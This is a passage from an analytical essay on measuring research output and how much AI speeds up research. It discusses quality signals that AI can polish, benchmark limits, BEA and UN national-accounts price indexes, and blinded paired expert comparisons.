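The tasks within a research project depend on each other too. Jones's model uses a single number for how far good work on one task can make up for poor work on another. He cites a study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields in which the median estimate of this number was about −1, which corresponds to Amdahl's law, where the slow tasks limit the whole project. The study compared people in research teams, so the figure may be different for AI. But if it is roughly right, the value of an improvement in coding depends on how fast the experiments run.

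Sums are also hard to estimate because a few results account for most of the value. Robbins and colleagues note that many patents are worth very little to their owners and a small number are worth a great deal. Suppose a field produces 10,000 results in a year, and one of them accounts for half of the total value. An analyst assesses a random sample of 100 and multiplies their combined value by 100. This method is right on average, but every individual estimate will be far off. The sample has a 99% chance of missing the big result, which gives an estimate of about half the true total, and a 1% chance of including it, which gives about 50 times the true total.

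Researchers can avoid adding up individual results if they can measure the combined effect directly. A laboratory could train one model with all of the past year's new methods and another with none of them, then compare the computation each needs to reach the same score. This accounts for overlaps and dependencies between the methods. It doesn't show how much each method contributed, but measuring the speed of research doesn't require that. However, it works only for results that serve a common purpose, and no similar experiment could combine a theorem with a new drug.

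National accounts deal with replacement more crudely, by assuming that research loses value at a fixed rate. According to Crawford and colleagues, BEA's rate is 40% a year for research by computer manufacturers and 10% a year for pharmaceutical research. At these rates, computer research keeps 22% of its value after three years, and drug research keeps 73%. BEA based the rates on how long research contributes to profits in each industry, using data from 1987 to 2007. The rates are reasonable industry averages, but they cannot show whether new methods have started to replace old ones faster.

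### When signs of quality lose their meaning

If computer buyers stop caring about processor speed, fast computers lose their price premium and the next hedonic regression will reflect this. Research has no such prices, so a sign of quality can lose its meaning long before anyone notices. AI makes this more likely because it can produce some of these signs much more easily than the quality they used to indicate. This has already happened with complex prose, which is no longer a reliable sign of a good paper.

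Suppose half of last year's 100 papers were well written. Of those, 60% were sound, compared with 20% of the others, so there were 40 sound papers in all. This year there are again 100 papers and the research is exactly as good, but AI has polished every paper. An index that still assumes 60% of well-written papers are sound would count 60 sound papers, a rise of 50%, when there are still only 40.

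Benchmark scores can mislead in the same way. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising the benchmarks used in AI research, from broad ones that are valuable in the rest of the economy. AI systems could improve quickly at narrow capabilities without getting much better at broad ones. An index based on the old relationship between scores and usefulness would then show rapid progress that few people outside the laboratory would notice.

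The remedy is to keep checking the signs of quality against direct assessment. If experts examined 100 randomly chosen papers from this year and found 40 sound, the 95% interval for the share of sound papers would run from about 30% to 50%, which would rule out the 60% estimated from polish. At a week per paper, the check would take one specialist about two years, so a field would need many reviewers to repeat it every year.

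Other signs of quality are harder to fake. A computer-checked proof is valid no matter who wrote it, and a high score on problems nobody has seen before is hard to get without real ability. Signs that a result is correct will therefore probably stay reliable longer than signs that it is important.

### Value and difficulty

Even a perfect measure of value would not show how much AI had helped, because results can become harder to find without becoming more valuable. Suppose a laboratory spends $1 billion a year on training, so each 1% gain in efficiency saves about $10 million. Its researchers spend 1,000 hours a year looking for such gains, and they start using AI in the second year.

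| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gains of 1% found | 10 | 10 |
| Value of the gains | $100 million | $100 million |
| Hours needed for each gain without AI | 100 | 200 |
| Output weighted by difficulty | 1,000 hours | 2,000 hours |

Output has not changed when weighted by value, but it has doubled when weighted by difficulty. Without AI, the researchers would have found only five gains in the second year, so their progress multiplier is two. Value weighting is right for judging how fast AI systems are improving, and difficulty weighting for judging how much AI contributes to research. No single index can track both, because they diverge whenever good ideas become harder to find.

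Jones's model keeps the difficulty of progress separate from its value. The rate of progress depends on the combined output of the research tasks multiplied by *Z*^*φ*, where *Z* is the current level of whatever the research is meant to improve and *φ* describes how past progress affects difficulty. If *φ* is 0, the same research always adds the same absolute amount, so its percentage gain halves each time *Z* doubles. If *φ* is 1, the percentage gain stays the same. Jones cites evidence that *φ* is below 1 for both economic growth and Moore's law. He suggests weighting the progress by its value only after this step, for example in extra economic output or years of healthy life.

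A price index for computers doesn't need this separation, because the market keeps value and cost close together. Buyers won't pay more for another computer than it is worth to them, and manufacturers won't keep selling computers for less than they cost to make. Nothing similar links the cost of a discovery to its value, so an experiment that starts an industry may cost less than one that finds nothing.

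Difficulty is also hard to define. Jones remarks that the central calculation in one large statistical analysis would take him a lifetime by hand, but his computer does it in a minute. Progress in economics has not sped up nearly that much. An index that measured difficulty in hours of work by hand would count one such analysis, run by a student in a morning, as a lifetime of research. A better standard is the time the work would take with the best tools other than AI. But as AI becomes part of ordinary software, researchers will find it harder to say which tools those are.

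### Valuing research at cost

National statisticians have to estimate research output every quarter despite these problems. They usually value research that organisations do for their own use at what it cost. If a company spends $10 million on its own research, the national accounts show $10 million of research output.

Turning that into a quantity requires a price index. A draft chapter for the 2025 System of National Accounts, the international manual for national accounts, explains that such an index is hard to build for research because much research has no market price and projects differ greatly. Under the draft, published by the United Nations, statisticians can use either the prices of research inputs, such as wages and materials, or a "pseudo output" price, an estimate that stands in for the missing price of results.

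With input prices, measured productivity cannot grow. The calculation is

quantity of output = spending on inputs / price of inputs = quantity of inputs,

so output divided by input always equals one. Suppose a laboratory employs 100 researchers at $200,000 each. If they make twice as many discoveries next year, the accounts will show the same output as before. If AI lets 50 researchers make the original number of discoveries, and the AI costs $2 million, spending falls from $20 million to $12 million. With no change in wages or other prices, the accounts will show a 40% fall in output. The United Nations draft acknowledges the same weakness for government services: deflating their costs leaves out changes in quality and productivity.

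BEA tries to correct for this. It began to treat research as investment in 2013, and its price index for research follows the rule that Robbins and colleagues proposed:

growth in the price of research = growth in input prices − growth in productivity.

Nobody has a good measure of productivity in research, so BEA instead uses the growth of multifactor productivity in American business as a whole. This is the growth in output that increases in labour and capital do not explain. In the trial by Robbins and colleagues, input prices for business research rose by 2.7% a year from 1998 to 2007. After the correction for productivity, the price of research rose by 1.2% a year.

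They chose such a broad figure because the alternatives disagreed. Productivity had grown at different rates in engineering, architecture, software publishing and medical laboratories, so choosing one of these to represent research would have been arbitrary. Estimates for research itself disagreed even more. Work by Corrado, Goodridge and Haskel implied that the price of research in the United Kingdom fell by 7.5% a year between the 1980s and 2005, but approvals of new drugs suggested that pharmaceutical research was becoming less productive. A price index for research companies based on patent counts also rose faster than input prices, which implies falling productivity.

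The choice of index determines whether research appears to grow. The table shows what each index would imply for a country whose research spending stayed the same for ten years.

| Price index | Yearly change | Quantity of research after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Input prices, US | +2.7% | 23% lower |
| Prices in the whole economy, US | +2.4% | 21% lower |
| Input prices less productivity growth, US | +1.2% | 11% lower |
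| Corrado and colleagues, UK | −7.5% | 118% higher |

Robbins and colleagues doubt that the last estimate measures research alone. It comes from productivity growth that other factors do not explain, so it may also include measurement errors and benefits from other companies' research. BEA's own price indexes show a similar reversal. The index in its earlier experimental accounts was based on the prices of products from research-intensive industries, such as computer chips, and fell in an average year. The index in the official accounts rises by about 2% a year, according to Crawford and colleagues.

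The price index for research has risen faster recently. FRED's *Gross Domestic Product* (2026), a data series published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, shows that the price of research was 4.1% higher at the end of 2025 than a year earlier. A laboratory that spent the same amount in both periods would therefore appear to have done 4% less research. The index would have risen by about as much even if AI laboratories had doubled their pace of discovery, because their discoveries don't affect the price of their inputs or, in the short run, the productivity of the whole economy.

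Some AI research falls outside this index because BEA counts research on software as investment in software. For programs that companies write for themselves, BEA's *Private Fixed Investment* (2019) describes an average of two indices, one for the quality-adjusted price of packaged software and one for input costs, corrected for productivity. If packaged software became cheaper, a laboratory that spent the same amount would appear to have produced more research software, whatever its researchers had done.

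The convention is consistent, easy to update and reasonable for its main purpose of including research in a country's total investment. Some projects succeed and others fail completely, but over a whole industry the cost roughly reflects what companies expected to gain. The 2025 manual calls for more consistent use of costs to value what organisations produce for themselves, and the United Nations expects this may noticeably change estimates of GDP. But national accounts cannot show whether AI has sped up research, because their figure for research productivity comes from outside research.

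### Where adjustment still works

Quality adjustment still works for narrow, recurring targets if the target stays the same, results are easy to check, and the people or AI systems doing the work don't already know the answer. Training a model to a set score and solving new problems of a standard type can both meet these conditions. This gives a price for reaching that target, which shouldn't be taken as the price of research in general.

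When a target becomes too easy, researchers can link it to a harder one by testing the same methods on both for a year. If the cost of reaching the old target falls fourfold during that year and the cost of reaching the new one falls threefold, the two are close enough to join into one series. If the costs fell fourfold and fortyfold, the targets would be measuring different things and should be published separately.

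For broader research, a range can be more useful than a single index. Suppose three ways of weighting results show that a laboratory's output grew 1.3-fold, 1.8-fold and 3-fold, while its research effort grew 1.2-fold. Research productivity rose under all three, by between 8% and 150%. If effort had doubled instead, the change in productivity would range from a 35% fall to a 50% rise, which would not show whether it had improved. The true figure can also lie outside the range if all the weights share a flaw, such as relying on polish, so at least one set of weights should come from an expert check of a random sample of results.

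Experts can also compare results directly. They would see two results at a time, one from each period, without being told the dates or whether AI had produced them. An editor would first rewrite both in the same style to remove the most obvious clues. A common model for such comparisons assumes that

chance of preferring A = value of A / (value of A + value of B).

If experts prefer the newer result in 60% of pairs, then under the model a typical newer result is worth 1.5 times as much as an older one. Careless judges would push that percentage towards 50%, so several experts should compare some of the same pairs to show how often they agree. The experts should judge separately how valuable each result is and how hard it would have been to find without AI.

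Experts who recognise an old result may know how it turned out, which would defeat the purpose of hiding its date, so the comparison works best for results from the last few years that have not become famous. This restriction excludes the few results likely to account for most of the value. Experts would have to assess those individually and revise their judgements as the results came into use.
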